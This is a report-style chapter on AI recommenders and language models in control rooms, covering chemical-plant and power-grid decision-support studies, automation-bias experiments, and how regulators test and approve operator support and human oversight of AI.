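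## AI recommendations and language models in control rooms

Engineers could write the rules of TCAS by hand because two aircraft on a collision course have only a few ways to avoid each other. A chemical plant or a power grid has far more variables and possible responses, so developers have turned to software that learns from data, trains in a simulator, or searches through more options than a person could check.

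These aids can do several things that a fixed alarm cannot. In the vessel with the restricted outlet, a program that has learned how the level and flows normally move together could flag the fault before any reading reaches its alarm threshold. It could then rank possible causes, such as a restricted outlet or a faulty flow meter, by how well each explains the readings. A search program could simulate hundreds of responses and propose the best few. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, could let the operator ask what has changed in the last ten minutes instead of opening six display pages.

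### A recommender for a simulated chemical plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a recommender for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In one scenario, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank fails while a pump keeps drawing methanol out. The pressure in the tank falls, and the tank could eventually implode.

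The recommender's main part is an influence diagram, a network that links the plant's variables to the operator's possible decisions and to the costs of outcomes such as an explosion. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. The researchers derived many of these tables from the plant's physical equations, so this part relies on expert knowledge rather than learning.

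To detect a fault, the program checks whether the readings belong together:

conflict = log [P(first reading) × P(second reading) ÷ P(both readings)]

A positive conflict value means that the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 80% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The conflict is log (0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01), or log 8, which is positive. The program then adds a possible fault to the calculation. If a control fault is present 1% of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.8% of the time, the result is log (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 0.008), or log 0.1, which is negative. The fault therefore explains the unusual combination, and the program reports the fault.

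The diagram then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. Like ACAS X, it recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. In this scenario it advises the operator to switch the nitrogen to manual control and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

A second program narrows that range to one number, in this case 5.6. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a penalty for every deviation from the target. The operator sees the number if it falls inside the diagram's range, and otherwise sees the range. This safeguard is sensible because it is easy to check that 5.6 lies between 4 and 7, even though it is hard to find out why a neural network produced it.

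The advice appears with the suspected fault and its possible consequences, beside the alarm list and the ordinary procedures. The operator decides whether to follow it. The advice can also change during an event. In another scenario, the nitrogen supply has failed, but the program first diagnoses a controller fault. Ten seconds later the flow is still low, so the program recommends starting the backup supply, which takes two minutes, and lowering the pump speed in the meantime.

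### Faster reactions and lower awareness

Forty-eight volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, ran the simulated plant. Twenty-five had the recommender, and the other 23 had only the on-screen procedures. The researchers analysed data from 21 people in each group. The table shows each group's average time from the start of the fault to switching the affected control to manual.

| Scenario | Without the recommender | With it | Significant difference? |
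|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Cooling control fails | 190 s | 117 s | No |

The recommender saved more than two and a half minutes in each of the first two scenarios. In the third, participants could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep a reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on the fault. The groups' overall performance did not differ in that scenario.

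Participants with the recommender scored significantly lower on SPAM, in which people answer questions during the task, but their SART self-ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's. This fits the earlier evidence that SART mostly records how people feel. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggested that people who worked through the full procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better.

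They also reported that the recommender lowered workload, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall workload score did not differ between the groups. Of its six components, only frustration was significantly lower with the recommender. If the recommender had no effect and the six tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result. Heart rate was also lower on average, but the difference was at the threshold for significance in one test and not significant in another.

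A second paper on the same simulator, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), reports in its abstract that the support increased situation awareness, but warns in its introduction that the support might reduce it. The SPAM result is more specific, though it comes from a single group of students.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the recommender for the same three scenarios they tested. The experiment therefore shows how people perform with an aid designed for the fault they face, but not what they would do if an unfamiliar fault led the aid to recommend the wrong valve with no sign of uncertainty, which is when lower awareness would do the most harm.

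### Predicting whether an operator will succeed

If software could tell that an operator was about to fail, it could offer help or call a colleague. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict failures from the simulator's logs, without eye trackers or other sensors on the operator. Its 92 participants were split into four groups with increasing support. The first had a basic alarm system, the second had a rationalised one, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI recommender as well. The last two groups probably overlap heavily with those in the 2024 study, since the set-ups match and many of the statistical results are nearly identical.

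The better of two models was 89.5% accurate at predicting whether a participant would handle the fault correctly. About 72% of the runs ended in success, so always predicting success would have been about 72% accurate. The model correctly predicted 78% of the failures.

This is a real improvement, but it isn't yet a warning system, because the model used totals from the whole scenario, including the number of alarms, which aren't available while there is still time to help. A failing plant also produces more alarms. In the cooling scenario, the researchers defined failure as reaching a particular high-temperature alarm, so the alarm count partly included the outcome being predicted. The model was also given the scenario, whereas identifying it may be a real operator's main difficulty.

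The two models disagreed about whether the recommender helped in the cooling scenario, the only one with an alarm flood.

| Support | Estimated success, Bayesian network | Estimated success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Plus on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Plus AI recommender | 31% | 45% |

People did best with rationalised alarms and paper procedures according to one model, and with all the aids combined according to the other, in which the recommender added only 2 points. When Amazu and colleagues compared the groups directly, they found significantly fewer failures with rationalised alarms than with basic ones, and no significant change from adding the recommender. This is a reason for a plant with a limited budget to rationalise its alarms before adding a recommender.

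Reaction time was not useful for predicting failure in either model. Faster reactions were the recommender's clearest benefit in the 2024 study, so this benefit may matter less than it seems. Switching to manual control in one minute instead of four is a good start, but the student still has to control the plant afterwards.

### GridOptions in the Dutch control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put a recommender called GridOptions in a real control room. It recommends ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can pay power stations to change their output, but they can sometimes relieve congestion for free by changing how lines connect inside a substation. The lines meet at thick metal conductors called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars splits the substation in two and shifts some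 of the power to other routes.

The number of possible combinations makes the problem difficult. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid, each with several possible arrangements. The program uses a fast approximate calculation to test the relevant combinations for each period of the next day, both with everything working and with any one component lost. It then assembles the good combinations into plans for the whole day.

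A plan that minimises the load on the lines may need constant switching, so the program looks for plans that make different trade-offs between load, the number of switching times and layout complexity. It groups similar plans and keeps a few from each group, typically 20 to 30 in all. TenneT's normal planning software then checks these plans with a full calculation. The operator sees a table comparing them hour by hour, with overloads in yellow or red, and can open the details of any plan.

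Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%, enough to keep a line heading for 110% of its limit at or below that limit. They illustrate this with an example day and leave an analysis of many days to a later article, so the figure is a promising early estimate.

The first deployment is less ambitious than the design. Calculating new plans every day would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand each one before using it. TenneT therefore gives them a fixed shortlist, which it might update once a month after discussing new plans with them. Each day the program only tests the plans on this list against the new forecast. A better plan may exist outside the list, but operators are more likely to notice something wrong with a plan they already know.

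### What operators and designers found

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool with its whole user group, eight senior operators. All eight completed 11 small tasks in the control room, and four did so without any help. Three operators also gave the tool a workload score of zero and a usability score of 92 out of 100, but the researchers had chosen two of these three because they had done very well on the tasks. Trust was more moderate, at 69 out of 100 across all eight operators.

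These results show that operators can use the tool, but not whether they choose better plans with it, because the evaluation had no comparison group and no case in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested this, and noted that results might differ in a more stressful situation.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, a 2025 paper by researchers and grid, rail and air traffic operators, lists several limitations of GridOptions. The tool gives no measure of uncertainty or reliability. Operators cannot enter a plan of their own and compare it with the tool's. The tool does not alert them when it recommends something they haven't seen before, and it is not integrated with the control room's other software. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn,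 Niforatos and Koster, likewise describes tools of this kind as one-way assistance.

An incident at TenneT shows why the missing uncertainty matters. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed the control room for two half-shifts. During one, the load on part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. When it reached 120%, the senior operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the grid unable to withstand the loss of another component. To restore that margin, he asked two producers to reduce their output. He later found the cause, a facility that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 megawatts.

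GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software, so any plan it had prepared would also have left out those 70 megawatts. Koster found that forecasts were up to three hours apart and that operators spent much of their effort checking them against live readings. The operators also checked GridOptions' options against their own judgment.

Other grid operators are working on similar tools. Planners at two European operators were testing a faster program in May 2026, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Managing congestion cost €2.9 billion in Germany in 2024, so the incentive is large. Britain's grid operator, NESO, concluded in *Network Topology Optimisation* that such a tool would let control room staff study more options, but the project ended with an implementation plan rather than a tool in use. Few published studies measure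 how these programs change operators' decisions.

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses an AI tool that goes beyond decision support. It determines how much balancing power the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview. OperAItor's agents for running chemical plants also go beyond decision support.

### Language models

A language model can combine readings, simulation results and procedures in a single answer. Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, built an assistant that does this for a test rig at Texas A&M University. The rig uses three connected loops of pipe to imitate the cooling system of a small reactor. Four electric heaters with a combined power of 15.7 kilowatts supply the heat in place of a nuclear core.

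The user types a question, and the system adds a description of the rig and its current state. ChatGPT identifies the user's request and the analysis needed to answer it. It then calls other software to run the analysis and turns the results into an explanation or a safety recommendation. A separate industrial controller handles the essential safety interlocks, so a bad answer cannot switch them off.

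This demonstrates what engineers can connect, but it should not count as evidence that operators do better with the assistant. The main accuracy figure that Lim and colleagues report, a typical error of 1.42°C in predicted temperatures, is for a separate neural network that forecasts the rig's behaviour. An assistant could receive a perfect forecast and still explain it badly, or answer a question the operator did not ask.

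Suppose an operator asks how long the 100-cubic-metre vessel will take to reach its high-level alarm. The assistant must fetch the right level and flows, check that they are current and do the calculation. An error at any step can produce a fluent but wrong answer. The operator can check the answer in a few seconds if ordinary software does the arithmetic and the answer shows each reading with its time. An operator who is told only "about 50 minutes" has to redo the work or trust the answer without checking it.

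The best controlled tests of language models with professionals come from medicine, although they use written cases rather than live monitors. In a trial published in 2024 by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the 74% for those with only their usual references. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to a capable model was not enough, perhaps because the physicians had no training in how to question it and often gave its answers too little weight.

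### One recommendation or several options

Designers disagree about what an AI aid should present. Aids usually give one recommendation and explain it. In a 2023 paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that this approach leaves people to accept or reject an answer they had no part in reaching. He also argued that the explanation mostly gives reasons for that answer, so people who reject it get little help finding another. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which people choose the possibilities they want to consider and the machine supplies evidence for and against each.

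For the vessel, such a display might look like this.

| Evidence | Restricted outlet | Faulty outflow meter |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow reads lower than inflow | For | For |
| Level is rising as fast as the flows imply | For | Against |
| Valve symbol shows the outlet open | Against | Neutral |

A program that recommended cutting the feed might cite only the first two lines. An operator who sees all three has a reason to send someone to look at the valve, because its symbol on the display can be wrong, as the equivalent symbol was at Milford Haven.

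The strongest objection to giving operators evidence about the possibilities they are considering, without a recommendation, is that it takes time. A pilot with 20 seconds before a collision needs to be told to climb and has no use for a table of reasons for descending. An operator may also fail to think of the right possibility, and the machine's evidence about the wrong ones will then not help much. If the machine is much more accurate than the person, hiding its preferred answer also withholds useful information.

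Few experiments have compared these approaches. In a 2024 study by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, people judged house prices with help from an AI. Those who received evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation, but they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. The participants were not operators and faced no emergency, so the result supports trying the approach in planning work more than in a fast upset.

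Viebahn and colleagues classify GridOptions as evaluative AI because it shows the advantages and disadvantages of several plans. It only partly follows Miller's proposal, since operators cannot yet use it to test their own ideas. But planning the next day's grid suits evaluative AI well because operators have hours to decide, several plans may be acceptable, and the choice depends on information the program does not have.

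A design can also combine the two forms by naming a preferred option and showing the best evidence against it. Operators who need a quick recommendation still get one, though some will probably read only the recommendation.

### Explanations and deciding first

Explanations often make an AI's advice more persuasive without helping people catch its mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, using an AI that was about as accurate as the people. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

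In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies with 731 participants, in which many of the tasks involved finding the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. People did not check the explanation when doing so took about as much effort as the task itself.

In a control room, "the model gave high weight to variable 14" would be a poor explanation because it gives the operator nothing to check. "Inflow is 3.0 and outflow is 1.8" is better, especially if both readings are on the same screen. The diagram in the formaldehyde study could supply the second kind of explanation because it can show which readings conflict.

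Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people liked them less, and they mostly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

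*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial published in 2025, tested whether 70 clinicians working with a language model set up for collaboration did better when they saw the model's opinion first or gave their own first. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference was not significant, so the trial gives little support to a rule that people must always decide first. Both groups scored higher than clinicians using ordinary references, who scored 75%. This is a much better result than the 2024 trial's, and the design of the collaboration may be one reason.

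Deciding first can also take too long in an emergency. The vessel operator with one minute to choose a response cannot spend 50 seconds forming an independent opinion and then compare it with the machine's recommendation. The method suits decisions like the next day's grid plan, where a wrong first impression wastes only a few minutes.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

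A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second comparison matters because, when an AI is better than the people using it, they can improve with its help and still do worse than the AI alone.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The combination tended to reduce performance on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to these results.

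Arithmetic accounts for much of this. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The operator corrects a share *c* of its wrong advice, but also rejects a share *r* of its right advice and then acts wrongly. The operator improves on the AI only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *r*

The table assumes that the operator corrects half of the AI's mistakes, which would be a very good performance.

| AI is right in | Operator must wrongly reject less than |
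|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 21% of right advice |
| 90% of cases | 5.6% of right advice |
| 95% of cases | 2.6% of right advice |
| 99% of cases | 0.5% of right advice |

As AI improves, operators have fewer of its mistakes to catch and are more likely to make the result worse when they override it. The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has become much more capable since. It now outperforms people on more tasks, and on such tasks people tend to make the AI's results worse.

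Newer experiments have found similar results. In the 2026 study of reliance described earlier, people who saw an AI's predictions still did much worse than if they had always copied them. In the 2025 clinical trial, the language model alone scored 90%, higher than both groups that worked with it, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This does not justify having operators follow every AI recommendation. The calculation counts every error equally, but one missed explosion can do more harm than a thousand unnecessary checks. Most of the experiments also gave the person and the AI the same information about a prepared case, whereas a control room operator can phone a power station, send a colleague to look at a valve or remember that a meter stuck last winter. TenneT's senior operator found the undeclared 70 megawatts by comparing the forecast with live measurements. A program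 that had only the forecast could not have found them, however accurate its calculations.

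## How operator support is tested and approved

A regulator has to judge a control room before anyone has used it in a real emergency. Nuclear regulators have the most detailed method for this, and the American version has influenced reviews elsewhere.

### What a nuclear regulator reviews

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) divides the review into twelve elements. The applicant first studies problems at earlier plants, splits the work between people and machines, and analyses each task. For the vessel with the restricted outlet, the task analysis would record that the operator needs the level, both flows, a control for the feed and three minutes to act. The displays, procedures and training then have to meet those needs.

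The analysis can also provide the criteria for passing later tests. *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes a safety-related upgrade at a US plant. Analysts drew decision ladders, which are diagrams of the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it, and used them to set acceptance criteria for the manual actions the upgrade affected.

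Reviewers then check the displays on paper in two ways. They compare the displays with the task analysis and record a discrepancy if a display is missing, is not precise enough or serves no task. They also compare the displays with the guidelines in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) updated. The new edition adds a section on how displays and other aids should work together to support a crew. HSE also recommends NUREG-0700 to other industries.

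A crew may still be unable to operate a control room that has passed both checks, so the applicant must also validate the whole system with real crews, normally in a full-scope simulator. The simulator should match the plant, including its lighting, noise and delays. The testers must have had no part in the design. The crews should be typical operators who have not rehearsed the scenarios, and the scenarios should not be mostly easy or familiar.

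Testers measure what happens to the plant, how well the crew performs its tasks, and the crew's errors, situation awareness and workload. The applicant must state in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. For the vessel, whether the crew cuts the feed before the automatic trip could be a pass/fail measure, and a workload rating could be diagnostic. If a crew misses a pass/fail criterion, the applicant must resolve the problem before accepting the design.

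### The validation of Olkiluoto 3

*Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes a full validation in 2019 at the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3. Six licensed crews each worked through two of four scenarios, and three crews attempted each scenario. The scenarios were planned to last three to six hours and included fire alarms, failed digital controls and phone calls from management.

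A crew succeeded if the scenario did not escalate unexpectedly, no major equipment was damaged and the crew caused no significant delay. Each scenario also had its own criteria, such as reaching 25% power in time. Crews could make mistakes, but they could not leave a serious one undetected and uncorrected. The study team judged whether smaller uncorrected errors were acceptable.

Situation awareness caused the most trouble. When asked about their next task, some operators answered "power increase up to 5%" and others "open valve No. 1". Both answers were correct, but the testers could not tell whether the operators understood the situation in the same way. In another scenario, a phone call was meant to persuade the crew to evacuate the control room. Some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others did not want to leave, partly because it was hard to make the danger feel real.

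The Finnish regulator used the results in deciding whether the plant was ready to load fuel. Leitner and Miller describe the method rather than the crews' scores, so their paper is better evidence that such a test is practical than that this control room is safe.

### What eight successful crews can show

Suppose crews fail a scenario with probability *p*. If their results are independent, the chance that *n* crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce that result only 5% of the time:

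*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Crews tested, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

Eight crews is a realistic sample size. An NRC study of control room staffing used eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland, and the disputed experiment on automated nuclear procedures also used eight. If one of the eight fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 31% to 47%. Each Olkiluoto scenario had only three crews, so the upper limit would be 63% even if none failed.

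One contributor to NEA (2021), a set of expert papers published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, argues that validation neither needs nor allows statistics. The contributor reasons that the plant must always be safe to operate, so every crew has to meet every criterion and a single failure is evidence of a problem. This is a sensible way to treat a failure, but it does not make eight successes any more informative. If one crew in five would fail in a given control room, an eight-crew test would still show no failures about 17% of the time.

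Under NUREG-0711, applicants should document the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions and allow a margin of error, but there is no minimum number of crews. Licensed crews are scarce, and *Novices as models of expert operators* describes NRC-backed experiments that used students instead, with simplified tasks and displays. Using students allows larger samples, but the results may not apply to professionals, who have years of practice with the full system.

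Testing earlier is another option. Ronald Boring of Idaho National Laboratory, another contributor to the NEA papers, complained that nuclear validation comes so late that there is little time to fix any problems found. NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) recommends a series of tests, starting with design concepts and individual subsystems. A South Korean design, the APR1400, went through eight preliminary validations before the final one.

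These tests can cover many more situations, but their crews can't simply be treated as one large sample. Experts who reviewed the NEA proposal doubted that raw data from different stages could be combined soundly, because the design changes between stages. The agency settled for combining the conclusions from each stage, which is a reasonable basis for engineering judgment but does not lower the 31%.

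### Predicting how long an operator will take

Models can compare far more designs than crews can test. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, predict how long an operator takes to complete one step on a digital nuclear display. Their equation can be written as

time = *a* × *n* × (1 + *s*) + *b* × *s* + *c* × *s* × *n* + *d* + *e* × log₂(distance ÷ 50 + 1)

Here *n* is the number of items on the screen, *s* is the share of item pairs with similar names, and distance is how far the cursor travels in pixels. The first term represents visual search and the second represents thinking. The third adds time when a crowded screen also has similar names, and the last two represent moving the cursor. The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for students and operators, and for easy, moderate and hard steps.

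On data not used to fit the model, the average error was 3.17 seconds per step. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.664, so the model accounted for about 44% of the variation. For 14 of the 69 combinations of step and group, the prediction was off by more than five seconds. The model predicted 16 seconds for one step that took students 25.

The total time given by the fitted equation is more believable than the times for its parts. For an operator on a hard step with average features, the equation gives about 11.9 seconds, of which 10.5 are for moving the cursor about 800 pixels. People normally do that in a second or two. The movement term probably includes time spent reading and checking, so a designer should hesitate before using it as a reason to move buttons closer together.

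Analysts need such times to compare how long a response takes with how long the operator has. The vessel operator has four minutes and needs three, which leaves a margin of one minute. If the response took 20 steps and every prediction was 3.17 seconds too low, the total would be 63 seconds too low, which is more than the margin. Overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out, but a model that omits rechecking may underestimate many steps.

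The model also learned only from successful attempts, so it cannot predict how often someone will choose the wrong control. Human reliability analysis estimates the rate of such errors, usually by starting with a basic error rate and adjusting it for conditions such as stress, training and display quality. Analysts can reach quite different rates for the same action. Both kinds of model are useful for choosing which designs and situations to test, but they are a poor substitute for testing.

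### How much safety a person can provide

Process plants have to estimate how often the operator will fail. Engineers list the protections between a fault and an accident, estimate how often each fails, and multiply the estimates. Under the usual limit, from the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, they must assume that the combination of an ordinary alarm and the operator's response fails at least one time in ten.

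Suppose the vessel's outlet blocks once in ten years and only the operator can prevent a spill:

0.1 faults a year × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one in a hundred years.

The multiplication is valid only if the fault does not also disable the alarm. Suppose a failed level sensor causes 30% of the faults, and the alarm uses the same sensor. The operator gets no warning in those cases, and the accident rate becomes

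0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.037 a year, or one in 27 years.

A second alarm for the same operator would not justify another factor of ten either, since someone who is overloaded or has misdiagnosed the fault may mishandle both. Companies also often give an alarm credit only if it leaves the operator at least ten minutes to respond, so the vessel's four-minute alarm might get none.

A plant that wants to claim better than one failure in ten for an operator's response to an alarm has to build the alarm to safety-system standards. The alarm's sensor and electronics must be separate from the ordinary control system, and the plant must calculate their failure rates and test them regularly. The EEMUA alarm guide adds that the alarm should have the highest priority and stay in view, the response should be simple and written down, and the plant should train operators in it and audit their performance.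 The guide advises against claiming better than one failure in 100 for any operator response.

By the calculation above, demonstrating a failure rate of no more than one in ten would take 29 crews without a failure, and one in 100 would take 299. These limits are therefore cautious conventions rather than measured values. The NRC instead asks for evidence about the particular action. According to the NEA report, an applicant who relies on a manual action has to analyse it, validate it in a preliminary test, include it in the full validation, and then keep checking that crews can still do it.

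### What the rules require

The main rules differ in how much they demand from the display and from the people who make it.

| Rule | What the operator must be able to see | Who must show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors, Part 53 | Safety readings, the actual state of safety equipment, and any safety system that is bypassed | The applicant, to the NRC |
| US airliners, section 25.1322 | Alerts ranked by urgency, with enough information to identify the problem and choose a response | The manufacturer, to the FAA |
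| US clinical software, 2026 guidance | The basis for each recommendation | Nobody before release if the software is exempt; otherwise the manufacturer, to the regulator |
| EASA's proposals for AI | The AI's output, with suitable explanation and an indication of its reliability | The applicant, to EASA |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | What the system can and cannot do, and how to interpret its output | The provider, often by assessing itself |

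Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route for reactors, has a general requirement that the design reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, according to ANS's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. Part 53's requirement to show equipment status directly would rule out an indirect indicator like the valve light at Three Mile Island.

NUREG-0711 was written for large water-cooled reactors, and some new designs may have no conventional control room or licensed operators. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) therefore tells reviewers to focus on the human actions that matter most to safety. This could save a lot of work on a simple reactor if the applicant has identified those actions correctly.

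### What the 737 MAX accidents changed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each, a faulty angle-of-attack reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it quickly.

The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault. The test pilots faced only the nose-down movement, while the accident crews also had a shaking control column and warnings about unreliable airspeed and altitude. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display.

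Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft.

The American alerting rule already required alerts to be intelligible when several occur together. It distinguishes warnings, which need an immediate response, from cautions, which need a response soon, and advisories, which may need one later. In December 2020 Congress went further and barred the FAA from certifying airliners, starting two years later, unless they have a system that makes these distinctions and helps crews decide what to deal with first. It also ordered a review of the assumptions that regulators and manufacturers make about how pilots respond.

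The deadline would have applied to two unfinished versions of the MAX, whose alerting system is derived from older 737s. Congress exempted them in December 2022 but required an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAX aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and existing aircraft must have them within three years of that certification. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots would be safer with similar cockpits across the fleet. That similarity is a real benefit, but preserving it can also keep an old alerting design in use after the deadline for replacing it.

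### Clinical software and AI

Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support to be more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

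The FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, inputs, logic and validation in plain language, and pointing out missing patient data. It is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. But a company claiming the exemption does not have to show the FDA that clinicians review that basis, or that they catch wrong recommendations when they do.

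EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. An applicant would have to show that explanations suit the user's task and that the system monitors whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. The specifications do not bind anyone until EASA adopts them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

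These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but left the oversight duty itself unchanged. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

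The listed uses include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. A program that only suggests grid plans may not count as a safety component. For infrastructure uses, the provider generally assesses its own compliance. Certified aircraft are covered by aviation law instead, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

### Whether the rules test oversight

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people often cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

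The experiments on automation bias support his first point. Warning operators that they may defer too much to a machine does not give them the time or information to check it, and an override button helps only if they notice the machine's mistake.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, and the Act separately requires risk management and testing. Technical standards could turn these requirements into trials with users, but neither the article nor the FDA exemption specifies a test in which real users receive wrong advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* concludes that existing rules for trustworthy AI need further specialisation for critical systems. A human overseer can still have value apart from catching errors, since someone remains responsible and can respond to circumstances the system was never built for.

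Another critic, Raposo (2026), argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic. Testing oversight would add to the cost and would be hard to justify for a program that sorts routine maintenance requests.

The case for testing with deliberate errors is much stronger when a program recommends actions in a control room, where operators already train in simulators. Trainers could occasionally have the program recommend the wrong valve and record whether anyone noticed. If operators caught 29 out of 29 independent errors, trainers could be 95% confident that operators miss no more than about one in ten under those conditions. The errors would have to be spread over many months of training, because operators who encounter several in one afternoon will start checking every recommendation.
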